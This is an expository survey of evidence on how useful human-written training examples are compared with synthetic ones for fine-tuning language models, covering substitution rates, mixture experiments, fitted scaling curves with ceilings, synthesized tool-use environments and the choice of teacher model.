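For Olmo 3, released in November 2025, the institute had newer models answer many of the same prompts. NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron models, from the same year, used about 33 million examples, two-thirds of them mathematics. People had posted the mathematics problems on an online forum, and models extracted them and wrote the solutions. In all three recipes, people supplied a good share of the questions and a much smaller share of the answers.

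Paid workers now do a good deal of judging model outputs. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies build their models, quotes Anthropic's description of the work it commissions for Claude: choosing between outputs, evaluating them against a range of criteria, and probing for safety weaknesses. The quoted tasks don't include writing answers, though the list may be incomplete.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement, according to leaked documents described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media. Ordinary ChatGPT users supply the requests, some of which contain sensitive personal information. ChatGPT responds, and hundreds of contractors rate the answers and criticize faults such as flattering the user.

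### When the human is using a model

Some of those contractors have been using AI to do the work. In September 2026, for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects, and two said that colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches doing so.

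Nobody has published a figure for how common this is, and the companies may not know. An internal document forbids reviewers to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repeated words, certain punctuation and suspiciously fast work, so a careful cheat will often escape. As a rough comparison from survey research, Stanford Graduate School of Business reports a study of around 800 people in which nearly a third of the participants from Prolific, a website that recruits research subjects, said they had used language models for some of their survey work. That figure is a share of participants rather than of answers, and training an AI is a different job with stricter rules.

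Hidden model use would make human data look more like synthetic data in an experiment. Take the earlier example of a 3-point gap and a slope of 2, where one human example is worth 4.5 synthetic ones. If a model had secretly written a third of the human set, and the gap shrank in proportion, the experiment would show a gap of 2 points and a substitution rate of

exp(2/2) ≈ 2.7.

Genuine human writing would be more useful than the experiment suggested. But some human work is careless, and a language model would probably do better. A contractor who had trained models for several companies told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

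Older datasets are less likely to contain model-written text passed off as human. Contributors finished Super-Natural Instructions and GSM8K before ChatGPT was released, so comparisons that use them largely avoid this problem. Dolly's writers worked in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was already popular, and Databricks had to trust them to follow its instructions not to use such tools.

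## Replacing human examples in fact checking and question answering

Most of the comparisons so far set an all-human dataset against an all-synthetic one. A developer who has some human examples, or can afford a few, also wants to know how well a mixture works. Ashok and May tested mixtures on two tasks in which the student works from a given text: fact verification, where it decides whether a claim about the text is true, and evidence-based question answering, where it answers a question about the text.

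### Same texts, different writers

The experiments used four datasets for each task. The fact-verification sets cover Wikipedia (FEVER), scientific abstracts (SciFact), news (FACTIFY) and short inference problems (WANLI). The question-answering sets cover children's stories (FairytaleQA), questions that build on one another (CoQA), recorded conversations (QAConv) and passages about cause and effect that the fine-tuned model has to apply to a new situation (ROPES).

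For each human example, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same evidence text and three random examples from the human training set. The model then wrote a new claim and label, or a new question and answer. People had written nearly all the evidence, so the synthetic examples still relied on human writing. When the prompt did not set the label, about 90% of the model's claims were true, compared with 33% to 60% in the human sets, so the researchers specified the label for each claim. They concede that this design favors synthetic data, because a developer with only three human examples could not draw new ones for every prompt and might not know the right balance of labels.

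The researchers then kept the number of training examples constant and raised the synthetic share step by step. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on each mix and always tested it on human-written questions.

### Nine-tenths synthetic

The scores below are for question answering and use BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short runs of words an answer shares with the reference answer.

| Synthetic share | FairytaleQA | CoQA | QAConv | ROPES |
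|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 47.9 | 35.1 | 67.0 |
| 25% | 40.0 | 44.1 | 33.5 | 67.2 |
| 50% | 39.2 | 38.7 | 33.1 | 63.1 |
| 75% | 39.7 | 46.4 | 34.2 | 67.4 |
| 90% | 38.1 | 44.5 | 34.8 | 71.0 |
| 100% | 30.1 | 18.2 | 30.2 | 62.1 |

On FairytaleQA, replacing the first 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones lowers the score by 1.2 points, and replacing the last 10% lowers it by another 8.0. The other three question answering datasets follow the same pattern, though on ROPES the student model does best with 90% synthetic data. That is probably noise, since CoQA scores drop by almost 8 points at 50% synthetic data and then recover. Fact verification results were similar. On all eight datasets, purely synthetic data did worse than the same amount of human data, and on almost all of them most of the loss came when the last human examples were replaced.

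Scores that stay flat until the human examples run out could mean that synthetic examples are as good as human ones, or that the student had more data than it needed. If 500 human examples were enough to reach 38 points on FairytaleQA, the table would look the same even if the 4,500 synthetic ones added nothing. We would need to train a student on the remaining human examples alone to tell which explanation is right, and an experiment that keeps the total number of examples constant can't do that.

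### The first 125 human examples

To look more closely at the smallest human shares, Ashok and May trained student models on 5,000 examples (500 for SciFact), of which 5%, 2.5% or none were human-written. They ran each version three times, and these are the averages for question answering.

| Human examples among 5,000 | FairytaleQA | CoQA | QAConv | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.4 | 19.1 | 35.2 | 59.6 |
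| 125 | 36.9 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 69.5 |
| 250 | 38.8 | 30.3 | 37.2 | 68.7 |

Replacing 125 synthetic examples with human ones raised the score in all twelve pairs of runs. The average gain ranged from 2 points on QAConv to 19 on CoQA, where one pair of runs differed by 27. Replacing another 125 helped only on FairytaleQA. With a total of 3,000 examples, 75 human ones were enough to raise the score. With a total of 1,000, 25 human examples usually helped, but the results were much less stable.

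The researchers found the same pattern with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as teachers, and with student models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. It also appeared in Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian, though scores began to drop at different points depending on the language.

The CoQA figures may be unreliable. On BERTScore, a looser measure of similarity, the fully synthetic CoQA student in the first experiment scored 53, while no student on the other three datasets scored below 87. This gap suggests that many of its answers were blank or garbled. The cause may be the learning rate, which was 0.01 for question answering, 200 times the rate Banerjee and colleagues used for the same type of fine-tuning. Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026), in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, found that fine-tuning failed outright more often on synthetic examples than on human ones. The 125 human examples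 may therefore help partly by keeping a badly tuned training run from going wrong.

### What the last human examples teach

Variety doesn't explain the difference. The synthetic fact-verification claims contained fewer duplicates than the human ones (5.5% against 20.3% on FEVER), and the synthetic questions drew on more parts of each text. But Ashok and May found that GPT-3.5 wrote longer questions and answers than people did, and that its examples copied more wording from the evidence, which people were more likely to rephrase. People also tended to ask about the beginning of a text.

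A model could learn most of these habits from a hundred examples, and the next thousand would only repeat them. On QAConv, losing these habits seems to explain most of the drop in exact matches. As the synthetic share of the data rises from 90% to 100%, the share of answers that match the reference exactly falls from 29.0% to 23.5%, but the share that contain the reference falls only from 36.0% to 34.3%. The model still found nearly as many answers but added extra words to more of them. On ROPES the two measures fall by 9.7 and 7.6 points, so there the model got more questions wrong.

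Another experiment supports the idea that the first human examples mainly teach the patterns of a particular dataset. The researchers trained student models on some of the fact-verification datasets and tested them on a different one. Scores still fell as the synthetic share rose, so human data had an advantage beyond familiarity with the test dataset. But the decline was steady, with no sharp drop when the last human examples were replaced. A few human examples had a disproportionately large effect only when they came from the same source as the test.

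This is less of a flaw for a developer than it sounds. If users ask short questions and want short answers, a model benefits from learning that. But learning that annotators seldom read past the first paragraph only helps it pass a test scored by the same annotators.

The copied wording may do more lasting harm, because a student model could learn to treat any claim that repeats the evidence as true. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) tested this with HANS, a set of problems meant to catch models that rely on such shortcuts. Further training on human examples usually helped more, or hurt less, than training on synthetic ones. But the predicted harm from synthetic data appeared clearly for only one of the starting models.

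None of these explanations has been proven. Ashok and May also compared the mistakes of models trained only on human data with those of models trained only on synthetic data, and found no pattern.

### A rate that changes with every purchase

Ashok and May also estimated the substitution rate directly, by adding 200 human examples to synthetic sets of various sizes, as described earlier. If the synthetic set has M examples, the fitted curve has slope b and the human examples add G points, the number of extra synthetic examples that would match them is

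M · (exp(G/b) − 1).

The same gain therefore takes more synthetic examples when the set is already large, which is one reason the estimates vary so much. The table shows the median for each dataset and the substitution rate, which is the median divided by 200. The last column shows the cost of the extra examples at $0.0008 each, the GPT-4.1 figure given earlier.

| Dataset | Synthetic examples that match 200 human ones | Substitution rate | Cost of the synthetic examples |
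|---|---|---|---|
| FairytaleQA | 36,901 | 185 | $30 |
| WANLI | 16,905 | 85 | $14 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 30 | $5 |
| FEVER | 236 | 1.2 | $0.19 |

FEVER's rate is low because the student models soon reached a score that more data of either kind did not improve. WANLI's "human" examples are partly synthetic, since GPT-3 drafted them and crowd workers revised and labeled them. Its rate of 85 suggests that human correction alone can be very valuable.

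These rates apply only to the first 200 human examples. The FairytaleQA scores show how quickly the value falls. Suppose that each doubling of the synthetic data adds 3 points, whatever the mixture, and that the first experiment also used 5,000 examples. (Both are assumptions, and a different slope would change the rates but not their order.) If swapping in h human examples raises the score by G, each of them is worth

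1 + 5,000 · (2^(G/3) − 1) / h

synthetic ones.

| Human examples already in the set | Human examples swapped in | Gain in BLEU | Synthetic examples each is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 8.6 | 250 |
| 125 | 125 | 1.8 | 22 |
| 500 | 4,500 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

One dataset thus gives substitution rates of 250 and 1.4, and the last gain is small enough to be noise. Any report of a single rate needs to include how many human examples the set already contained.

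Ashok and May gave every example equal weight in training, so 125 human examples made up only 2.5% of the training data. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024) found in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* that choosing the right weights was crucial when combining a small real dataset with a larger substitute. Counting each of the 125 human examples 39 times would give the human and synthetic data equal influence, and might make the first few human examples even more valuable.

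### When to pay for people

Human examples are cheaper when the substitution rate is higher than the ratio of human to synthetic prices. (The paper reverses this ratio for WANLI, describing a synthetic example that costs over 73 times as much as a human one.) At the 25 to 1 price ratio in Unnatural Instructions, human examples would have been cheaper on every dataset in the table except FEVER. At the 130 to 1 that Banerjee and colleagues estimate for chatbot data, they would be cheaper only on FairytaleQA. With GPT-4.1, a human-written pair costs at least 400 times as much as a generated one, so synthetic data are cheaper on all four datasets.

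By that arithmetic, the paper's economic argument no longer holds because prices have fallen. But 200 human examples would cost only $66 to $530 at the earlier estimates, a small sum for almost any project. The $30 alternative on FairytaleQA assumes a fitted curve holds for tens of thousands of examples, and the real scores may level off first. Checking the generated examples at a cent each would also raise the $30 to about $400. A developer needs some human examples for testing anyway, so buying a couple of hundred more seems easy to justify, though buying the next 4,500 is much harder.

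### Later tests

Work from 2025 and 2026 partly supports these findings. *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?* (2026) similarly replaced real training data with synthetic audio in speech recognition. The model got 8.7% of words wrong when trained on all-real data, 8.5% with 30% synthetic data, 9.3% with 50% and 10.3% with 90%, compared with 10.9% without any of this training. At 90% synthetic, the model had lost about 70% of the benefit of training on real speech, whereas the FairytaleQA student had lost almost nothing, so 90% is clearly not a general threshold.

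Pecher and colleagues compared human and synthetic training sets of up to 400 examples for classifying short texts in 11 languages, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to generate the synthetic examples. The two kinds were about equally useful up to 100 examples. After that, scores kept rising with human data but began to stagnate with synthetic data, leaving a gap of up to 10 points in the languages with less training text and up to 5 in English and German. This fits Ashok and May's results if synthetic examples soon stop adding new information, because a few human examples can then supply what thousands of synthetic ones lack. Prompting the Llama model for variety, which Pecher and colleagues did not do, might have delayed the stagnation.

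In other cases, synthetic data worked better than human data. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) describes models that sort software requirements into types. Training on synthetic data beat training on human data by 7.8 points at recognizing security requirements and by 15.4 at recognizing defects, but did worse by 7.9 and 9.5 points on two other tasks. The researchers used the best of several synthetic sets for each task, which biases the comparison in favor of synthetic data.

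In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) report a counterexample in question answering. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B to answer questions about a Samsung television from its manual. One training set had 534 questions by professional annotators, and two others had 416 questions that either Llama-3 or GPT-4o wrote from the same sections of the manual. Three human judges rated 82 of 100 answers good after training on Llama-3's questions, 78 after GPT-4o's and at most 70 after the annotators'. The model without fine-tuning got 75, so training on the human questions seems not to have helped.

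But models had written the answers in every set, so this tests only who should write the questions. Ashok and May replaced both the questions and the answers, and some of the loss they found came from answers of the wrong length, which would not matter much to judges looking for errors. A lead of 12 answers in 100 is also barely larger than chance would explain.

Adding synthetic data to a complete human set is safer than replacing the human data. *Enhancing Health Fact-Checking with LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that adding synthetic data raised a fact checker's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.741 to as much as 0.792. But in one group of runs, only six of the ten settings beat the human data alone.

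All these tasks are narrow, and most have a single right answer in a fixed form. General instructions are different, and the nearest evidence comes from the chatbot and summarization experiments of Banerjee and colleagues, who spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human preference data and the rest on synthetic data. On average, the mixtures almost never beat the better of the two pure sources. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarize, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons with a reference summary, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best purely synthetic set.

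Banerjee and colleagues advise developers to commit to one source, but they did not test the mixtures that helped most in question answering, where Ashok and May saw the largest gains between zero and 2.5% human data. Synthetic examples are so cheap that even 5% of the budget buys a great many, yet human examples still made up 13% to 44% of the examples in the chatbot mixtures and 22% to 60% in the summarization mixtures. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a small amount of carefully targeted human data could improve the best performance a synthetic set can reach.

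## Generating more from a fixed source

A developer with a few hundred human examples can have a teacher model generate as many more from them as the budget allows. Xwin-Math and X-Coder expanded a fixed set of human problems this way, and their scores were still rising when the researchers stopped adding data. But on the human-made Super-Natural Instructions, adding new tasks kept improving the model, while adding more examples of the same tasks soon stopped helping.

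Researchers now distinguish source expansion, which enlarges a synthetic set by adding new seed material or a new teacher, from fixed-source synthesis, which generates more examples from the same seeds with the same teacher. Fixed-source synthesis is cheaper and easier, but the added examples may eventually contain nothing new for the model to learn.

### A curve with a ceiling

The straight line a + b log N can't describe running out, because it rises forever. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, proposed a curve with a limit:

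L(D) = B / (D_l + D^β) + E.

Here L(D) is the model's error after fine-tuning on an amount D of data. E is the error that remains however much data the developer adds, and β sets how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as D grows. D_l, the "pre-learned data size", represents what the model learned about the task in pretraining. With no fine-tuning data the error is B/D_l + E, so fine-tuning data can reduce it by at most B/D_l.

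While D^β is small compared with D_l, adding data hardly changes the error. Lin and colleagues call this the pre-power phase. Once D^β is much larger than D_l, the error above E shrinks in proportion to D^−β. Accuracy therefore follows an S-shape when plotted against the logarithm of D. The curve is steepest when D^β = D_l, where half of the possible improvement is complete. A straight line fits the middle of the S fairly well but fits the ends poorly. The S-shape would explain why the Xwin-Math student improved slowly on competition problems up to 7,500 examples and much faster after that.

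### Half a million web pages

In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) fitted the curve to synthetic mathematics problems. Their system, SynthLLM, generates problems from web pages instead of a small set of seed problems. They collected about 520,000 mathematics pages and had Mistral-Large write questions from them in three ways.

In the simplest method, the model copied any questions already on a page and added a few inspired by it. In the second, the model listed the page's topics and concepts, then wrote questions that combined some of them. The third method combined concepts from different pages. The researchers linked concepts that occurred on the same page into a network, took a short random walk through it to pick a combination, and gave the model the two pages that best matched that combination. Student models with 3 billion parameters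 averaged 37.8% on six mathematics tests when trained on questions from the first method, 39.6% with the second and 40.3% with the third.

Qwen2.5-Math-72B wrote the answers, and nobody checked them. The full set had 7.4 million examples, or 4.5 billion tokens. Qin and colleagues trained three sizes of Llama model on subsets from 100,000 examples upward and measured their error on MATH. The rectified curve fitted well, and a version without D_l did not, presumably because the models had already learned some mathematics. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, had the lowest β, so it gained less from each increase in data.

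| Training tokens | 3-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion, measured | 60.0 | 71.3 |
| 10 billion, predicted | 64.6 | 73.2 |
| 50 billion, predicted | 74.7 | 78.6 |
| 300 billion, predicted | 80.9 | 81.6 |
| 1 trillion, predicted | 83.1 | 82.6 |
| 4 trillion, predicted | 84.4 | 83.2 |

Microsoft Research Asia's *SynthLLM*, a summary of the work for a general audience, lists among the key findings that performance levels off at 300 billion tokens. That figure comes from extending the fitted curve to 67 times the largest dataset. In the experiments, scores were still rising. Between 3.2 million and 7.4 million examples, the larger student gained 5.2 points and the smaller one 5.7.

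The predictions also put the smaller student ahead of the larger one from 1 trillion tokens on, which is hard to believe because both are Llama models trained on the same data. This suggests that the fitted ceilings are off by at least a point or two. A small error in β or E has little effect on predictions within the range of the data but a large effect far outside it.

The curve doesn't separate the two kinds of growth either. If the subsets were random and the pages contributed equally, a subset of 100,000 examples would draw on about 90,000 pages, and one of 1.6 million would draw on about 95% of all the pages. Beyond that size, adding examples mostly meant adding questions about the same pages. To reach 300 billion tokens from these pages, the model would have to write around 950 questions about each, compared with 14 in the experiment.

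Qin and colleagues ran a smaller test with a fixed source of 2,000 pages, generating up to 150 questions from each. With the two methods that recombine concepts, the student was still improving at 150 questions per page. They also extracted about 6,500 existing questions from the same pages and expanded them to 300,000, either by rephrasing them or by having the model write from the point of view of an invented person. Scores stopped rising with both of these methods. How long a fixed source keeps producing useful data therefore depends on the generation method.

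A broad source seems to help most on unfamiliar tests. The 8-billion-parameter student trained on 3.2 million examples scored slightly lower on GSM8K and MATH than one trained on the 14 million examples of OpenMathInstruct-2, which came from GSM8K and MATH seeds. On the other four tests, it scored 2.5 to 5.1 points higher. The two datasets had different teachers, so the source may not be the only cause of these gains.

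### From 1 answer per question to 32

In July 2026, another group of researchers tested fixed-source synthesis on its own by changing only the number of answers per question. They used multiple-choice questions in mathematics and in physics, with two teacher models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the older Qwen2.5-72B. Each teacher answered every question until a judge model with the answer key had marked 32 of its answers correct. The researchers then trained student models on the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 correct answers to each question. Each student answered every test question eight times, and most scores are averages over three training runs.

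| Correct answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 to Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 29.3 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 34.7 | 36.7 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 to Llama-3.1-8B, physics | 25.1 | 26.0 | 26.5 | 29.1 | 31.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B to Qwen2-7B, physics | 21.5 | 22.6 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 25.6 | 26.2 |

Going from 1 answer per question to 32, with no new questions, added between 4.7 and 9.3 points in these three cases. Some of that gain may come from longer training, since every student made eight passes through its data and the largest set is 32 times the size of the smallest.

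### Why the gains shrink

The researchers explain the curves with a simple model. Suppose the test draws on a large number of small skills, such as a particular way of simplifying an integral, and the student learns a skill as soon as one training answer uses it. Call one answer to every question a round. If a skill appears in a round with probability q, the chance that it is still missing after r rounds is (1 − q)^r. The student's score is then

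P(r) = P_max − average of (1 − q)^r,

where the average gives each skill the weight it has in the test.

After the first few rounds, nearly all the remaining gap is due to rare skills. A skill with a 50% chance of appearing in each round has only a 0.4% chance of being missing after 8 rounds. A skill with a 1% chance is still missing 92% of the time after 8 rounds and 72% of the time after 32.

For rare skills, (1 − q)^r is close to e^(−rq). The researchers assume that the density of skills near q = 0 follows a power law, c·q^(α−1), as earlier work on language models suggests. The gap is then

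∫ e^(−rq) · c·q^(α−1) dq, taken from 0 to infinity.

Substituting u = rq brings r outside the integral and leaves

r^(−α) · c ∫ e^(−u) · u^(α−1) du.

The second part no longer depends on r, so it is a constant, A. The result is

P(r) = P_max − A·r^(−α).

This is the rectified law without D_l, but the ceiling has a different cause. In the rectified law, E depends on the task and the student. Here P_max is lower than it could be because some skills never appear in this teacher's answers to these questions (q = 0). Generating more answers can't add those skills, though a new question or a better teacher might.

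A fit to the last row of the table gives

P(r) ≈ 27.8 − 6.4·r^(−0.4).

Going from 1 to 32 answers per question raises the student's score by nearly 5 points, to 1.6 points below its ceiling. Halving the remaining gap takes 2^(1/0.4) ≈ 5.7 times as many answers, or about 180 per question. Coming within a tenth of a point of the ceiling takes more than 32,000 per question.

### How sure is the ceiling?

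A curve that levels off at 30 instead of 27.8 fits the same six scores almost equally well, so the fit is weak evidence of where the ceiling is. To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to the scores for up to 16 answers and predicted the score for 32. Across both subjects and four pairs of teacher and student, its predictions were off by 0.45 points on average. Assuming no further change after 16 answers gave an average error of 0.85 points, and a straight line on a logarithmic axis gave 0.54.

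The formula with a ceiling thus beats a line without one by less than a tenth of a point. The scores of Llama students taught by DeepSeek do not clearly flatten on a logarithmic axis, and in mathematics each of the last three doublings added about 2 points. The evidence for a ceiling is stronger with the weaker teacher, Qwen2.5-72B. Llama students trained on its answers did no better with 32 answers than with 16 in either subject.

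The model's first assumption is also optimistic, because language models often need to be trained on something many times before they can use it. The researchers tested only the curve the model predicts. Diminishing returns per answer are well established here, but that does not by itself confirm the curve, because a straight line on a logarithmic axis also shows diminishing returns.

### New questions or more answers

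The researchers next kept the number of training examples fixed and compared the full set of real questions with a random half and a random quarter, giving the smaller sets more answers per question. For example, a student might train on one answer to every question or on four answers to each question in the quarter set.

In physics, using all the questions was best at every size. In mathematics, it made no difference at small sizes but was better at larger ones. The skill model predicts this, since the smaller set of questions runs out of common skills sooner.

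A larger test used about 324,000 science and technology questions from an NVIDIA collection, with Qwen3-4B as the student and 1,024 questions for validation. Adding new questions with one answer each raised the score steeply, while adding answers to a fixed set of 80,000 or 160,000 questions raised it only marginally. This advantage grew with the budget.

These comparisons match the number of examples but not their cost. An extra answer costs a fraction of a cent, while a new question from a paid writer costs at least 30 cents by the earlier estimates, and the method also needs a reliable answer key. For a developer who has used up the free collections, several hundred more answers may still be the better purchase, at least until the curve is nearly flat.

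The researchers also had DeepSeek-V3.1 write new questions, about four times as many as there were seed questions. With the same number of answers per question, the student trained on the generated questions beat the one trained on the seed questions, but it also had about four times as many examples. When the researchers matched the number of examples by giving the seed questions four times as many answers, the student trained on the seed questions did better. Much of the apparent benefit of synthetic questions can therefore come from having more examples.

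Changing how the teacher answered did not help either. The researchers tried lowering randomness, using invented personas, choosing the most varied answers, and correcting wrong answers, among other methods. In mathematics, the eight variants scored between 1.0 points below and 0.35 points above the plain method, averaged over all sizes.

One variant in physics bears on the earlier disagreement about filtering. Removing the correctness check raised the share of wrong answers from 3% to 43%, yet the student scored 0.3 points higher. The plain method drops a question if the teacher can't produce enough correct answers to it, so removing the check also brought back hard questions. When the set of questions was kept the same, removing the check lowered the score by 0.5 points. Both differences are small, but they are consistent with the programming experiments, where discarding hard problems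 did more harm than keeping wrong solutions.

### When synthetic questions win

The finding that synthetic questions did worse seems to contradict Xwin-Math and X-Coder, where students trained on model-written problems far outperformed students trained on human ones. It also seems to contradict *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs* (Chan, Pu and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Scale AI, which supplies training data. The paper compared three uses of a teacher: writing new answers to the seed questions, rephrasing the seed questions, and writing new questions. It varied both the number of seeds and the number of requests the developer could afford to send to the teacher. New answers worked best when there were few requests per seed, and new questions worked best when there were many.

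The fitted curve suggests how both results can be right. Doubling the number of answers per question adds about 1.6 points when starting from one answer, 0.4 from 32, and 0.2 from 128. Because this gain keeps shrinking, synthetic questions may be worse than extra answers at first and still overtake them later. The July 2026 test covered 4 to 32 examples per seed question, while Xwin-Math generated 64 problems for every competition seed and 128 for every grade-school one.

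The comparisons also use different baselines for the synthetic problems. Li and colleagues never trained a student on hundreds of thousands of answers to the human problems, so it is unknown how much of Xwin-Math's 32-point gain could have come from more answers alone. X-Coder is stronger evidence because its data produced better results than a dataset with about 26 solutions per real problem, though an older teacher had written those solutions.

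The results probably also depended on how much the new questions differed from the seeds. In the July 2026 test, the prompt required each new question to match one seed question in field and subfield and to be similarly difficult. The same model then wrote both the answer and the answer key, so a mistake in the key could cause the judge to reject a correct answer. X-Coder combined features from different seeds. It also used several teachers, and adding teachers is another way to expand the source.

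The source is only loosely fixed, because a model that writes a question can draw on everything it learned in pretraining. How much the seeds limit it depends on the prompt. A close variation on one seed adds little more than another answer to the same question would, but a problem that combines ideas from very different seeds may add a lot, even without new human-written material.

### New apps for tool-using agents

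Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026) tested this kind of variety on a large scale in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*. They trained models to carry out tasks in software, such as placing an order in a shopping app. To complete a task, a model has to find the right functions, call them in the right order and react to the results.

The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight categories of app and a set of prompts. From these, and without internet access, it wrote 64 apps with 10,472 functions in total, then the tasks, the databases the apps run on, a program to check each result and a solution to every task. The researchers kept a task only if the checking program rejected the initial database and accepted the database after the solution had run. GLM-5.2, the teacher, had up to four attempts at each task, and its first success became the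 training example. The study had no human-written comparison set.

Szot and colleagues trained 849 student models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on different data mixtures. They scored each one on AppWorld, an existing test with its own apps, and on four held-out apps from their own system. They scaled the scores so that 0 means no improvement over the untrained student and 1 means the best result any student achieved.

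For the 9-billion-parameter student, the best way to divide a budget changed as the budget grew. Eight apps worked best with 64 to 512 tasks, and 64 apps were clearly best from 4,096 tasks on. Even at 1,024 tasks per app, the tasks used only 51% of the median app's functions, so the eight apps had not been exhausted. Reusing a task with a different database also became more useful as the budget grew. One database per task was best up to 512 examples, two up to 4,096, and four beyond that.

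The fitted law has one factor for the ceiling and one for progress toward it:

P = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A·S·D)) · σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν.

A is the number of apps, S the number of databases per task, D the number of batches of data in each database and T the number of tasks per app. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps each factor between 0 and 1. For the 9-billion-parameter student, c₀ is −0.25 and c₁ is 0.236. Eight apps with one database per task and two batches of data give a ceiling of

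σ(−0.25 + 0.236 × log₂ 16) ≈ 0.67.

It rises to 0.80 with 64 apps, and to 0.89 with four databases per task and four batches in each. Adding more tasks per app brings the student closer to its ceiling but does not change the ceiling.

The researchers tested the law on the quarter of runs that used the most computing, which they had left out of the fit. Its average error was 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.17 for a version based only on the number of tasks. This is good evidence that the mixture matters, but weaker evidence for the exact formula, which assumes that doubling the apps, the databases or the amount of data always raises the ceiling equally.

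They also compared two mixtures of 32,768 tasks. The narrow one had 32 apps, 1,024 tasks per app and one database per task. The broad one had 64 apps, 128 tasks per app and four databases per task. These are the results for the 9-billion-parameter student, including those on ASTRA-Bench and BFCL, two more existing tests of tool use.

| Test | No training | Narrow mixture | Broad mixture | All 458,752 tasks, four passes |
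|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 26.4 | 53.0 | 56.2 | 77.0 |
| ASTRA-Bench | 71.8 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 76.8 |
| BFCL | 39.3 | 47.5 | 49.9 | 53.6 |
| Held-out apps | 1.5 | 56.0 | 63.0 | 64.0 |

The broad mixture scores higher in every comparison, by 1.3 to 7 points. Its databases also contained more irrelevant data, so some of the gain comes from harder examples. On AppWorld the difference is small compared with the 20.8 points gained by using all the tasks and training for longer. According to the fitted law, more tasks per app could have raised the broad mixture's score by only about 7%, so the three extra passes through the data probably account for much of the 20.8-point gain.

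The researchers also trained the same student on Nemotron-Agentic, an NVIDIA collection of 335,000 examples in which a language model simulated the tools' responses. Despite the dataset's size, the student scored 20.8 on AppWorld, lower than the untrained model.

This was a fixed source by the strict definition, because one model wrote every app from the same eight categories. But each new app still raised the performance that training could reach, so the source was far from exhausted at 64 apps. New material for a synthetic set evidently doesn't have to come from people, if the generator can produce something different and a program can check that it works. Szot and colleagues concede that text written from scratch lacks the depth of a real user's long email threads and documents, which their system doesn't try to imitate.

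### Better teachers and better-suited teachers

A developer can also expand the source by changing the teacher. The July 2026 experiment compared two teachers on the same seed questions. These are the students' scores with 32 answers per question.

| Student | Subject | Qwen2.5-72B's answers | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Mathematics | 33.8 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 34.0 | 38.6 |
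| Qwen2-7B | Physics | 26.2 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Physics | 26.7 | 32.7 |

The stronger teacher adds 4.0 to 8.6 points. For Qwen2-7B in physics, the fitted ceiling with the weaker teacher was about 27.8. If that estimate is right, changing the teacher raised the score more than any number of additional answers from the weaker teacher would have. Part of the advantage may be that more hard questions stay in the training set, because a better teacher can give 32 correct answers to more of them.

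Two teachers are too few to establish that a stronger teacher is always better. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports on 55 pairings of eleven teachers with five students, all trained on long reasoning, and its results suggest otherwise. The results for three of the teachers illustrate this.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen-3-14B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
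|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 53.4 | 45.0 | 22.0 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 47.3 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 47.9 | 40.7 | 15.2 | 22.9 |

The first two teachers do equally well on the tests, but R1's students score 2.3 to 6.1 points higher than the other's. GPT-OSS-120B scores less than 3 points below R1, but its students score 6.6 to 12.9 points below R1's. Nemotron-Super has only 49 billion parameters to R1's 671 billion, yet three of the five students did better with it than with R1, though the largest did not. Guha and colleagues were similarly surprised to find that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1.

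The two experiments are compatible if a teacher's ability matters a great deal when the gap is wide, as between DeepSeek-V3.1 and a model from an earlier generation, but matters less among the best models. Among those, the style and length of the reasoning may decide how much a given student can learn from it. The paper with the larger comparison proposes a measure, the Rank-Surprisal Ratio, for choosing both teachers and individual solutions to suit the student, and reports that it works better than existing methods. A developer without such a measure can have several teachers answer the same few thousand questions and train a small student on each set of answers, which costs far less than generating a million examples with a poorly suited teacher.

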